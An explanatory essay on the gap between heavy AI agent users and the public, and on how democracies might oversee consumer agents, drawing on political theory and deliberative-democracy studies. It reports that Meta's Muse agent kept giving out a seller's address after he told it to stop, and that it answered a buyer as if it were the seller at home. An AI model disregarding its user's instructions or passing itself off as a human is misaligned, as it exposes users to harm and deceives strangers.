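# Awareness gaps between heavy AI agent users and the public, and what they mean for democratic oversight

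## What AI agents are and what overseeing them requires

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, files, email or payments. A chatbot only replies. Programmers took up agents first and other office workers followed. Since September 2026 Meta and OpenAI have both offered always-on agents to ordinary consumers, for jobs like watching apartment listings or ordering dinner. People who regularly delegate substantial work to agents are heavy agent users. They are still a small group. (Surveys often measure heavy chatbot use instead, which is a different habit.)

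The awareness gap is the difference between heavy users of AI agents and everyone else in having heard of agents, having used them, and knowing what they can now do. The gap matters politically because agents can affect people who never chose to use one, such as when they write to strangers or spend money in shops. In a democracy, the public expects some say over a technology like that, either directly or through people who answer to the public. People disagree about whether the public can have that say while most of its members barely know the technology.

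### One agent and one invoice

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, launched a line of consumer agents called Dots on September 29, 2026. A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. On personal accounts, only people paying at least $100 a month could have one until December 2, when OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 plan.

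*OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that one early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

A chatbot would only have drafted some text. The tester would have had to remember the invoice himself, ask for the draft, type in the details, copy the result into an email and send it.

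The tester's story is short, but we can infer most of the steps from how the product generally works. A new dot can reach only its own virtual computer in the cloud, and it asks for permission to use other tools as tasks require them, as Voorhees (2026) found when he set one up for *OpenAI's Dots*. So at some point the tester must have given his dot access to his email, or wherever he tracks what people owe him. The user also gives the dot a goal and defines what it can do on its own, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

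The next stage, which an ordinary chatbot lacks, is what OpenAI calls proactive research. When nobody has given it a task, a dot reads through the connected apps looking for something useful to do. Riley writes that the connections are read-only during this time, so the dot cannot send messages or change anything. This research is presumably how the missing invoice turned up.

Sending the invoice is more serious than finding it because it changes something in the world. Any action that could affect the user's accounts or share information must first pass an automatic check, which OpenAI calls auto-review, and a separate monitoring system can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) explains that users can add their own rules to block certain actions or require approval for them, and that only the user can do some tasks,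 such as changing a password. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

### Who can see what

The tester could see nearly everything the dot did. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a dot's profile page lists what it is working on, what it is monitoring in the background and what it has finished. Users can also open the dot's cloud computer at any time and watch. But Voorhees complained in October that search did not work in his dot's conversation, so he had to scroll back through a long day's messages to find things. Users also have to read the log for it to help, and OpenAI tells them to review consequential work because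 the agents "can still make mistakes".

The person who opened the invoice at the publication saw much less. When an agent sends email through a user's connected account, it comes from the user's address. iGeeksBlog's *I tried ChatGPT's new send email feature* reviews a simpler tool than Dots, but its finding that the message looked like any other in the Sent folder probably applies to Dots too. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a dot as "an extension of you", and emails from the dot and the user look the same to the recipient.

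A person who receives a message from an AI agent may not be able to tell that software wrote it. This hardly matters for an invoice that the sender approved, but it mattered more in a case described in Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer, was selling a second-hand keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and had let Muse, Meta's personal agent, handle conversations with buyers. Muse accepted a man's offer and gave him the address of an apartment building in Toronto. When the man arrived with his family and wrote from outside, Muse answered, "Yep I'm here!" Robb was out and did not know that he had a buyer. The messages had come from Robb's account in the first person, so the buyer had no reason to suspect software. The anecdote comes from a site devoted to chatbot failures and does not show how often such things happen.

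An agent can also affect people without sending them a message. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and send texts through Apple's Messages app. The person who installs it has to approve the access, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that the other people in those conversations do not. OpenAI says the plugin reads messages only when the user asks and does not automatically upload the history. A friend whose texts are in that history has no obvious way to learn that the plugin is installed.

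Some of this may change soon. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses, so that a user can copy one in on a scheduling thread. The other people on the thread would then at least see an extra address, though they might not know what it was.

A regulator or a reporter has even less to go on, since neither is party to the exchange. They can read what the company publishes, test the product with their own account, and look for technical traces, which exist in some places. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue on MIT's website, describes the agent that OpenAI offered before Dots. When that agent visited a website, its requests could carry a cryptographic signature alongside the generic label that an ordinary Chrome browser sends. Site owners could therefore recognise the agent if they checked the signature, but would have taken it for a person using Chrome if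 they looked only at the label. None of this helps someone tell whether an email came from an agent.

Testing a product can be an effective way to reveal its failures. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that Operator, an early OpenAI agent, had spent $31 on a dozen eggs. AARP, the American association for older people, later retold the story for its readers. Fowler's story shows that the failure was possible but not how many other people overpaid for eggs, because he could see only what an agent did for him.

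Outsiders depend largely on the companies for numbers like that. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), for example, studies Codex, an OpenAI agent that began as a programming tool, and could not have been done without the company's records. OpenAI had an AI model read the transcripts of a random 0.1% of individual users and estimate how long the delegated tasks would have taken a person. The company calls this estimate directional rather than exact.

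The same study measures work in output tokens, the units of text that an AI system produces, so a few heavy users can account for a large share of the total. Among OpenAI's own staff, the average worker produced a little over 85% of their output tokens with Codex, but Codex accounted for 99.8% of the company's weekly total because those who use it tend to produce many more tokens than those who don't.

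### Three levels of awareness

There are three levels of awareness of AI agents. The lowest is having heard of them, the next is having used one, and the highest is knowing which actions current agents can take, with whose permission, and how they tend to fail. The first two are the easiest to ask about in surveys.

A person can know the first well and be badly out of date on the third, mostly because the products change so fast. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which narrated its work as it went. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT* reported that critical tasks such as sending an email required "active supervision". When a site asked for a login, the agent paused so that the user could take over the browser, according to OpenAI's help pages. Someone who read this in 2025 came away with a correct picture of a tool that worked while its owner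 watched. By December 2026 a dot keeps working after its owner has closed the app, and with permission it can fill in saved passwords by itself. OpenAI has added a notice to *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) saying that the post is outdated, but nobody sends that notice to the people who have already read it.

People learn little about agents from using a chatbot. OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT* (2026) advises beginners to use the app's Chat section for quick answers and its Work section for larger tasks. A person could spend an hour a day in Chat, feel that they know AI well, and never see an agent carry out a task.

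Knowing how one agent works also doesn't reliably tell people how another does, so users of different products can give different, correct answers about whether an agent asks before acting. A dot's user approves every purchase. With the Apple Messages plugin, the user can approve texts before they go out or let ChatGPT send them automatically, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's security newsletter. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, may write and send an email its user has never seen unless the user has turned on the setting that prevents this, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*.

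Users learn what an agent does mainly by seeing it happen, so even hands-on experience leaves gaps in what they know. Robb reviews technology for a living and had set up Muse himself. He says he told it to stop giving out his address, tested the instruction with friends, and saw it share the address again.

The first people to encounter it are OpenAI's Pro subscribers, whom the company described to reporters as "really eager early adopters" who had helped improve Dots, Forlini writes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that a limited rollout would help the company and its users learn how people use the feature. He also said that Dots need a lot of computing power. Price can't fully explain the differences in what people know, though, since most of what people do with Muse is free.

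Researchers can measure gaps in awareness without assuming that people worry about agents only because they know too little. Talk of a gap can suggest that assumption, which social scientists call the deficit model and many of them reject. Someone who has never used an agent may have good reasons to dislike the idea of one answering their letters, and heavy users may be wrong about things that matter.

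### Four steps of oversight

Democratic oversight here means the public's ability, directly or through bodies answerable to it, to notice a deployment, understand it, judge it and change it. Several groups share this work. Citizens vote and complain, and agents also write to them. Legislators make the rules and set the budgets of the agencies that enforce them. Regulators apply those rules to particular companies, sometimes with the power to demand documents. Journalists investigate and publish what they find. Mini-publics, which are groups of citizens chosen by lot to resemble the population, study a question and then give a view.

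Of the four steps, noticing depends most on what ordinary people know. The keyboard buyer was the only person involved from outside that building, and no official was going to read his messages. To notice anything, he would have needed to know that an agent might be running a seller's account. That is hardly more than the lowest level of awareness, but a great many people would need it, because nobody can predict who will encounter an agent. Others can still take on part of the job. A rule that made agents identify themselves would spare recipients the guesswork, and a duty on companies to report deployments would inform a regulator.

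Understanding is easier to delegate. If the buyer had complained, someone would have had to establish what Robb had permitted, whether that included accepting a lower price, why the instruction about the address failed, and how many other sellers had the same trouble. This takes a lot of time and access to records, but a few competent people can do it for everyone. Technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform public decisions, is a long-standing attempt to set up permanent institutions for this work. The rest of the public needs to hear the findings and have some reason to trust the people who made them.

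It is harder to say who should do the judging. One question is whether an agent selling something for its owner should be free to write as "I". An investigation can supply relevant facts, but the answer depends on how much weight to give the seller's convenience against the buyer's wish to know whom he is dealing with, and an engineer has no special authority on that. People still delegate such judgments all the time. They elect representatives, and they rely on information shortcuts, which are cues, such as a trusted body's verdict, that let them judge roughly as they would if they were well informed. They can also delegate to a mini-public, such as a deliberative poll or a citizens' assembly. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey the members before and after briefing, expert questioning and small-group discussion, usually with a control group for comparison. In a citizens' assembly,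 the members meet over several days or weekends and write joint recommendations. Each of these arrangements requires less of the general public than a referendum would, but people still need to know enough to choose whom to trust and to object when that trust turns out to be misplaced. The main positions differ partly on how much knowledge is enough.

Institutions make nearly all changes to AI agent deployments. A legislature can pass a law, a regulator can order a fix, a court can award damages, and the company can change a default setting overnight. Public knowledge affects these decisions indirectly, when voters raise the matter or customers leave. Timing may also matter, because by the time people know a technology's effects, it has become hard to change, a problem scholars call the Collingridge dilemma.

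## Does the gap threaten democratic oversight? The case for and the case against

Some of the best-known warnings about the awareness gap come from heavy users of AI agents. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote on X that two groups were talking past each other. One group had tried the free version of ChatGPT the year before and still judged AI by it, often laughing at its mistakes. The other paid for the best agents and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research, where Karpathy found recent progress staggering.

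Karpathy thought both groups were describing something real. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, Karpathy writes that OpenAI's voice mode will "fumble the dumbest questions" while its paid Codex agent spends an hour restructuring an entire code base. He gives two reasons why technical work has gained most. Developers can train models by rewarding code that passes its tests, whereas writing is much harder to score. Technical work is also worth more to business customers, so the companies concentrate on it. If Karpathy is right, someone who uses the newest model for recipes and letters could still miss most of the change.

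The products can mislead people too. Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode then ran on a model with an April 2024 knowledge cutoff, much older and weaker than OpenAI's best. Most people would expect the AI they can talk to to be the smartest one.

### A parallel world

Four months earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had made a broader case in "Silent Sirens, Flashing For Us All", an essay in issue 438 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025). The essay begins with a period when a new baby kept him away from AI. Walking around his town, he saw no drones or self-driving cars, and his social media feeds looked much as they always had. Then, while his family slept, he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a simulation of predators and prey. It was ready in about five minutes. He had once spent several weeks building something similar while teaching himself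 to program.

Clark says few people see what current AI can do, because a person has to be curious, afford a powerful system, turn that curiosity into a task the system can attempt, and have time to experiment. He predicted that by the summer of 2026 many people who work with frontier AI would feel that they lived "in a parallel world to people who don't". He expected the feeling to be justified, because an economy of AI systems trading with one another would grow quickly and mostly out of sight, and would seem "somewhat ghostly" even to the people at its centre.

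In April 2026 the news site Axios added a third group, resisters, who "understand AI, think they know where it's headed and want no part of it". *The three realities of AI* also describes doubters, who still see AI as glitchy chatbots, and power users, who run agents around the clock. Karpathy told a podcast that he spent 16 hours a day giving agents commands.

Karpathy and Clark were writing about what people understand and did not spell out what follows for democracy. Getting from their observations to a threat to oversight takes an argument roughly like this:

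1. People demand oversight only of what they notice.
2. Most people do not notice most of what AI agents do.
3. When the public makes no demands, the people who already use and sell agents set the rules.

If all of this is true, the people who receive agents' emails or compete with agents for an apartment will have little say in the rules. This could happen without bad intentions. Someone who saves an hour by letting Muse answer buyers has little reason to think about how it affects the buyers. Scholars of the press have long linked knowledge to power. Donohue, Tichenor and Olien argued in *Mass Media Functions, Knowledge and Social Control* (1973) that controlling knowledge is central to gaining and keeping power.

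### Why more news might not close the gap

News coverage may not inform everyone about agents equally. *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (Tichenor, Donohue and Olien, 1970) proposed what became known as the knowledge-gap hypothesis. It holds that as the media carry more information on a subject, people of higher socioeconomic status learn it faster than others, so the gap in knowledge between them tends to widen, though everyone may learn something. The researchers used education as their measure of status and suggested several reasons why it would help: better-educated people read more easily, already know more about the subject, have more people to discuss it with, and are the readers newspapers write for.

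Their clearest evidence came from American polls, taken repeatedly between 1949 and 1965, on whether people would reach the moon in the foreseeable future. The share who thought so rose from under 20% to over 80% among the college-educated, and reached 38% among people with only a grade-school education.

Tichenor and colleagues also looked at a current events test given during a newspaper strike in 1959. A researcher had put 11 questions to people in a town where the strike had lasted a week and in a nearby town that still had its paper. College-educated people outscored high-school graduates by 1.08 questions in the town with a newspaper but by only 0.44 in the town without one. This fits the hypothesis, since the better educated had more news to lose, but the towns differed in other ways and nobody had tested their residents before the strike. The team's own experiment, in which 600 people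 in Minneapolis and St Paul read science articles, gave weaker support. Education correlated slightly more strongly with understanding for heavily publicised topics, but no correlation was above 0.29, and among the first articles people read the differences were too small to rule out chance.

Later work has mostly supported the hypothesis. In *What we do and don't know*, Lind and Boomgaarden pooled studies published between 1966 and 2018 and found support for the hypothesis's central claim that more media information widens the knowledge gap. They also found that better-educated people know more only where the topic is politically uncontested. If AI agents become a partisan issue, education may stop predicting who understands them.

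The knowledge gap hypothesis may not apply to AI agents. Tichenor and colleagues meant it for news of general interest and said it need not hold for subjects that interest particular audiences, such as stock prices or lawn care. Agents are partly that kind of subject, so a plumber who uses an agent to send invoices may know more about agents than a professor who has never tried one.

I think another of their observations fits agents better than the hypothesis does. They noticed that newspapers tend to drop a subject before most people have learned about it, especially in science, where each development makes the last one old news. Once people had gone into orbit, the press mostly ignored satellites. Coverage of agents could easily follow the same pattern, and many readers would still picture the supervised agent of 2025.

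### The citizen in the back row

The journalist Walter Lippmann would not have expected better coverage to help much. In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) compared the private citizen to "a deaf spectator in the back row", affected by public business that is mostly invisible to him. Democratic theory seemed to expect this person to have an opinion on everything from Brooklyn's subways to the Manchurian Railway while earning a living and raising children. Lippmann spent most of his working day following public affairs and still could not keep up with every issue. He had never met anyone who could, "from a President of the United States to a professor of political science". He argued that schools could not solve this, because new problems appear faster than teachers can explain them.

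Good intentions would not solve the problem either. Lippmann tells the story of a thoughtful professor who walks into a tree at twilight, raises his hat and apologises to it. The professor is polite but has the facts wrong. The man who came to buy Robb's keyboard was in a similar position when he wrote to the seller from outside the building and Muse replied.

Lippmann only partly supports people who worry about the awareness gap, though. He would have agreed that most people will not notice what agents do, but he thought the same about tariffs, and about experts outside their own field. He saw such gaps as a normal part of modern life, and thought the sensible response was to ask less of the public. He wanted the public to step in only occasionally, when insiders could not settle a conflict themselves, and otherwise to leave the substance to them.

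His account leaves out one difference between agents and tariffs. Spectators may take part in what an agent does without knowing it, like the person who turned up at an apartment to collect a keyboard.

### Where the shoe pinches

The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but not his conclusion. *The Public and Its Problems* (Dewey, 1927) defines a public as the people affected indirectly by what others do, seriously enough that somebody should look after their interests. Dewey argued that these people know things experts don't. The person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. He also warned that experts who lose touch with ordinary people become a class with private interests, and so lose the knowledge they need to serve anyone else.

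If Dewey is right, oversight can work without most people understanding agents. The keyboard buyer did not know how Muse handles its instructions, but he knew that the seller wasn't home, which is the first thing a regulator would need to hear.

Publics in Dewey's sense do sometimes form. The education scholar Amy Shuffelton sees one in the Chicago teachers' strike of 2012, which began after Mayor Rahm Emanuel lengthened the school day and year without a proportional rise in pay. Parents could see that the school day had changed without knowing any theory of education. They backed the strike along with teachers, and both groups were concerned about the "expert" advisers in the background.

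A famous case similar to Dewey's example of the shoe comes from Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986 rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills there, and the British government stopped farmers in the affected areas from selling their sheep. Officials first expected the ban to last about three weeks, but some farms were still under restrictions 25 years later.

The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and studied what had gone wrong. Government scientists had assumed that the caesium would soon become locked in the soil, as it does in clay. The soil on the Cumbrian hills is acid and peaty, so the caesium stayed available to the grass and the sheep went on eating it. The scientists also misjudged the sheep when they fenced some into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would help. Farmers told them that hill sheep are used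 to roaming and would do badly in pens, and the scientists eventually gave up the experiment.

Wynne's work became a standard argument against the deficit model because the farmers had their own reasons to distrust the officials, which a course in radiation physics would not have changed. The officials had been confident and wrong, and many farmers remembered the secrecy around a 1957 fire at Windscale, the nearby nuclear site.

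### A slower kind of change

A separate argument against alarm is that AI may change people's lives more slowly than its capabilities improve. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they hold that the pace of its effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in the models. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years.

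Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this idea in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean they expect small effects. One of their examples is a tool the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did very well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

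Kapoor and colleagues do not discuss the awareness gap, but their argument fairly clearly implies that it would matter less if agents can change hospitals and courts only as fast as those institutions reorganize. Many nurses, clerks and patients would then see the changes happen, even if most of them had an out-of-date idea of the latest model. The three researchers still want serious reform of institutions and think that society has badly neglected its resilience to AI's risks.

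### What heavy users get wrong

Heavy users certainly know more than the public about what agents can do, but there are reasons to discount their judgment on other matters. People who are alarmed by the gap tend to assume that heavy users understand the whole situation clearly.

If Karpathy is right that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result, then programmers and mathematicians mostly see it at its best. They may expect too much of it where no comparable check exists, such as on whether an agent treated a stranger fairly. Kapoor and colleagues likewise see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. On a verifiable task, Clark reports in *Import AI 480* that a startup using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture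 about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. The system had a complete proof within three days, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

Clark also has a financial interest in agents, because he helped found a company that sells them. Axios cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often, and takes it as a sign of a new economic gap. Experienced users may have improved with practice. But people who get poor results also tend to stop using AI, so those who remain may be the ones whose work suited it from the start.

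Even well-informed people change their minds about agents quickly. In October 2025 Karpathy said that agents able to work like an employee or an intern "just don't work" and would take about a decade. He had also found programming agents unhelpful on a project of his own. By February 2026 he was writing that programming agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since. Willison noted that Karpathy's October definition of an agent was demanding, so this is less of a reversal than it looks. Still, a newspaper reader who adopted his October view and kept it would have sounded like one of the doubters by April.

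### Does the argument hold?

It is not quite true that people demand oversight only of what they notice. Most of us want somebody to inspect restaurant kitchens and aircraft engines that we will never see. The resisters in Axios's account object to AI in general, whether or not an agent has ever written to them. (Axios offers no measurement to show that they understand AI, so this is best read as a reporter's impression.)

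Still, what people notice does seem to affect what they object to. Axios describes protests in San Francisco, where many AI companies have their offices, and in towns that developers have picked for new data centres. In Indianapolis, a legislator said that someone had fired shots at his home and left a note reading "no more data centers". Clark had listed data centres among the few physical signs of the AI economy. A town that blocks a data centre may save its water or keep its electricity bills down, but that would not help the keyboard buyer. So a weaker version of the claim still holds. People can want oversight of AI without noticing agents, but they will probably direct their demands at the parts they can see.

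Most people don't notice what agents do, but what matters for oversight is whether they notice when an agent does something to them. Nobody notices most of what goes on in other people's inboxes, and much of it is none of their business. Nor does oversight require people to know about everything that impresses heavy users. Clark's simulation of predators and prey, for example, was remarkable but affected nobody else.

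I think Dewey's side is weakest when people can't tell what is harming them. Cumbrian farmers knew about the ban because it stopped them from selling their sheep, and Chicago's parents knew who had changed the school day. But someone looking for an apartment may find that every good one goes within minutes of being listed and have no idea why. Other people's agents may be watching the listings all night, or the market may just be tight. Dewey recognised this problem himself. He thought that people in modern societies often suffer from distant decisions without being able to trace the harm to its source, and that a public cannot organise until its members can do so.

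The argument from slow institutions applies to some uses of agents better than others. A hospital that wants to use agents has to train staff and change its procedures, and any of those staff might object. Robb only had to connect an app to his account. Consumer agents can reach strangers without any organisation having to change first, so those strangers may get no warning.

Neither side says much about the possibility that heavy users are also losing track of progress. Clark argues in *Import AI 480* that science and technology now advance faster than people can make sense of them, and he includes himself and his colleagues. If he is right, bringing everyone up to heavy users' level would not be enough.

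The claim that users and sellers set the rules when the public is quiet is true in a narrow sense, because companies choose the defaults and users choose the permissions. But users and sellers don't always want the same thing. Robb would presumably have welcomed a rule that required Muse to keep to his instructions. Fraud and consumer protection laws also apply to agents without anyone having to campaign for them, and officials can act on a problem that most voters have never heard of.

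The public's silence is still a problem. An AI company can pay people to follow every draft rule and comment on it, but nobody represents the people who receive emails from agents, and most of them don't know that they are a group. On some questions, users and the companies that sell agents may both want rules that go against the recipients' interests. For example, both might prefer an agent that writes as "I" if buyers reply more readily when they think a person wrote to them. Whether heavy users want different rules from everyone else is a separate question.

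### What the two sides expect to find

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts that researchers could check. If the knowledge-gap hypothesis applies to agents, more news about them should leave less-educated people further behind. A follower of Dewey would instead expect the people agents affect to catch up first, whatever their schooling. Surveys that ask the public the same questions every year could show which is happening.

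Data on how often people realise that an agent has affected them would be even more useful. A company could pick a random sample of messages that its agents sent to strangers, and researchers could ask the recipients whether they had suspected that software wrote them. If most had, or if people with a complaint could usually work out where to take it, the case that the gap threatens oversight would be much weaker.

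The two sides also disagree about how much weight heavy users' opinions deserve. If ordinary people moved towards those opinions after studying agents carefully and hearing from both critics and enthusiasts, that would suggest heavy users hold them because of what they know. If people's views stayed the same or moved the other way, enthusiasm or self-interest would become a more likely explanation.

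Timing is harder to test because it depends on whether agents become difficult to regulate before their effects are widely known. Kapoor and colleagues' argument suggests that slow-moving institutions will leave some time to correct mistakes. Clark, however, expected the AI economy to move much faster than everything else.

Finally, the public's ignorance would be much less dangerous if regulators or reporters could find harmful deployments without waiting for complaints. If they depend on tips from people like the keyboard buyer, it matters a great deal whether those people know what to report.

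## Who should oversee agents when most people do not know them? Three answers

Long before AI agents existed, political theorists were asking how a public can oversee things it barely understands, because voters know little about most of what governments do. Three of their answers could apply to agents. A small group of ordinary citizens could study agents on everyone's behalf, institutions could watch the companies behind them and act on complaints, or the people who already understand agents could make the rules.

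### Informed citizens

James Fishkin, the political scientist who invented the deliberative poll, distrusts ordinary polls on unfamiliar subjects. If a pollster asks a thousand people whether an AI agent should have to identify itself, many will make up an answer on the spot. In a deliberative poll, participants answer, study the subject, and then answer again. Fishkin claims that the second answers show what the whole public would think if it had a good chance to study the subject too.

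The claim depends on random selection. Members chosen at random should resemble everyone else in their politics and incomes, and also in ways that no survey measures, such as how they feel about talking to machines. If they change their minds after learning more, the rest of the public would probably have changed in the same direction given the same information. A control group, which answers both surveys without attending, helps rule out a news story as the cause of the change.

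People can refuse the invitation, and those who accept may be keener on technology than those who don't. A one-sided briefing could push members towards its author's preferred answer, and a confident speaker could do the same in a small group. Because agents can change quickly, a briefing booklet written in spring may also be out of date by autumn.

Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, argues for using such panels on AI. Siu is associate director of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run two forums with Meta for 1,500 people from six countries. In 2025 the lab announced another, on AI agents, with companies including Microsoft and PayPal. Siu argues that people who struggle with the technical details can still raise questions that a company's own staff would miss. But the companies can ignore the results, and Siu writes that voluntary experiments are not enough.

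Even a perfect panel informs only its own members. In *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, the political scientists Warren and Gastil (2015) suggest that other people can use the panel as a trusted proxy, much as a patient relies on a doctor without studying medicine. They think it makes sense to trust someone on a subject if that person is competent and wants roughly what you want. Lobbyists and politicians are often competent, but they tend to use their knowledge to defend a side they have already taken. Citizens without strong opinions are less biased but know less. A panel could be both informed and less biased, because its members study the subject and random selection keeps committed partisans from taking over.

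Their first example is the citizens' assembly that British Columbia, Canada, set up in 2004 to review how the province elects its legislature. The assembly included a man and a woman from each electoral district. After ten months, over 90% of the members backed a switch to a fairly complicated system in which voters rank the candidates. In a referendum in May 2005, 57.7% of voters agreed, just short of the 60% the law required.

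Most of those voters knew very little about the new system. According to surveys that Warren and Gastil cite, many looked instead at who was proposing it. About three fifths mainly wanted to know whether the assembly's members were people like them. A better-educated group also asked whether the members knew what they were doing. People who knew more about the assembly were more likely to trust it, and those who trusted it were more likely to vote yes.

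By the time the province voted again in 2009, the public had forgotten the assembly, and the yes vote fell to 39%. Warren and Gastil read the fall as support for their theory. It may be, but other things also changed in those four years.

If they are right, a panel does little for people who have never heard of it, which is the weakest part of the idea. Oregon has tried harder than most places to inform voters about a panel's findings. Its Citizens' Initiative Review brings together about two dozen voters for up to five days to study a measure on the state's ballot. They write a one-page statement, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every registered household. In 2010 one panel opposed, by 21 to 3, a measure on mandatory minimum sentences that had close to 70% support. In an online experiment, 40% of voters who read the panel's statement favoured the measure, compared with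 two thirds of those who had not seen it, but the measure still passed.

Only 40% of Oregon's voters had heard of the review that year. The share reached 54% by 2014, and two thirds of those people, or about 36% of voters, read the statements. In the 2014 survey, 58% said they had learned of the review from the pamphlet and 25% from the news. A panel on AI agents would usually have no ballot measure, and so no pamphlet, which means it would have to rely on the news.

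Outsiders also need a reason to trust the panel, and a company that sponsors one about its own product has an interest in the result, so sponsors often hand the work to an independent organiser. Meta worked with Stanford on its forum, but people who hear about the forum may not know that.

### Watchful institutions

Panels meet occasionally, and somebody has to keep watch between meetings. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) described two ways in which the US Congress can oversee the agencies that carry out its laws. The first, called a police patrol, is routine inspection, in which Congress looks for problems by reading documents, commissioning studies, making field visits and holding hearings. With the second, a fire alarm, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to complain and waits for them to do so. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare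 list those means as access to information, standing to challenge an agency's decisions in court, and help in acting together.

Patrols take a lot of officials' time, and an inspector may spend weeks looking at things that are going well. Alarms take less of their time because other people do the watching and alert officials to problems. Congress may therefore be overseeing its agencies even when it holds few hearings, and an agency that expects complaints may behave better before anyone makes one.

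The same distinction applies to how a regulator oversees an AI company. A regulator on patrol might open its own Muse account every month and test whether the agent gives out an address after being told to keep it private. If the law allowed, it might also ask OpenAI for a sample of the actions that auto-review had let through. A regulator that relied on alarms would open a complaints line and wait for people to report problems.

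Alarms let people report problems with a technology they don't understand, but those people may blame its user instead. The keyboard buyer could have reported the wasted trip without knowing how Muse works, but would probably have blamed Robb. If a hundred buyers had the same experience, they might each complain about a different rude seller, and nobody would notice that all the sellers used the same product.

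A regulator that relied on alarms would therefore get a distorted picture. It would hear about the $31 eggs, because users can see what their agents did and know which company to blame. It would hear much less from recipients, and nothing from an apartment hunter who kept losing to other people's agents without knowing it. If it received few complaints, it could not tell whether agents rarely harm strangers or strangers rarely recognise agents. A label on every message would help the keyboard buyer but not the apartment hunter.

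Some complaints will also be misleading, since a rival company might report Muse just to hurt Meta. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) asked when legislators can learn from a patrol or an alarm. Some scholars had assumed that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, and others that oversight is enough to stop them. Voters who rely on somebody else's verdict also need to know when they can learn from it.

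### How little voters need to know

Institutions that answer to the public need voters who can judge them, and most voters will rely on information shortcuts to do so. A well-known test of one shortcut comes from California, where voters faced five competing car insurance measures in 1988. Premiums were rising fast, the legislature was deadlocked, and the campaigns spent over $80 million. The measures did not line up with the two main parties, so voters could not just follow their party.

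Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used an exit poll in which voters said how they had voted, which measures would, for example, give good drivers a discount, and which side the insurance industry was on. He then sorted the voters by how much they knew about the measures and whether they knew the industry's position.

Poorly informed voters who knew the insurance industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed ones, differing by less than 2.5 percentage points on all five ballot measures. Those who did not know it differed from well-informed voters by between 8 and 49 points. The difference was largest on Proposition 103, which the insurers opposed and the consumer activist Ralph Nader supported. Many people seem to have used the industry's position as a shortcut by voting against whatever it wanted.

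The match came partly from how Lupia scored knowledge. A voter who left a box blank could earn a point whenever the right answer was no, so people who were guessing could pass as well informed. If wrong guesses lose points and blanks score zero, the poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position are 3 to 8 points from the well informed, still much closer than those who did not know it, who are 11 to 36 points away.

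People can vote as well-informed voters do and still vote against their own views. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins surveyed 1,002 voters leaving polling places in San Diego in 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to get at least half their power from renewable sources by 2025. As in the earlier study, people who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted much like people who knew the basic facts. But neither group was better than uninformed voters at matching their votes to their own views on renewable energy. Most people's votes matched their views, whatever they knew. Most of those whose votes didn't match supported renewable energy but voted no, perhaps because voting no feels safer when a measure is complicated.

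This is fairly comforting on a subject like energy, where people already know roughly what they want, but far fewer are likely to have a settled view on whether an agent should write as "I".

People without a good shortcut can also make serious mistakes. Lupia (1991), in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, showed that rational voters who lack certain kinds of information can vote for the outcome they like least, which gives wealthy interests a chance to manipulate the result.

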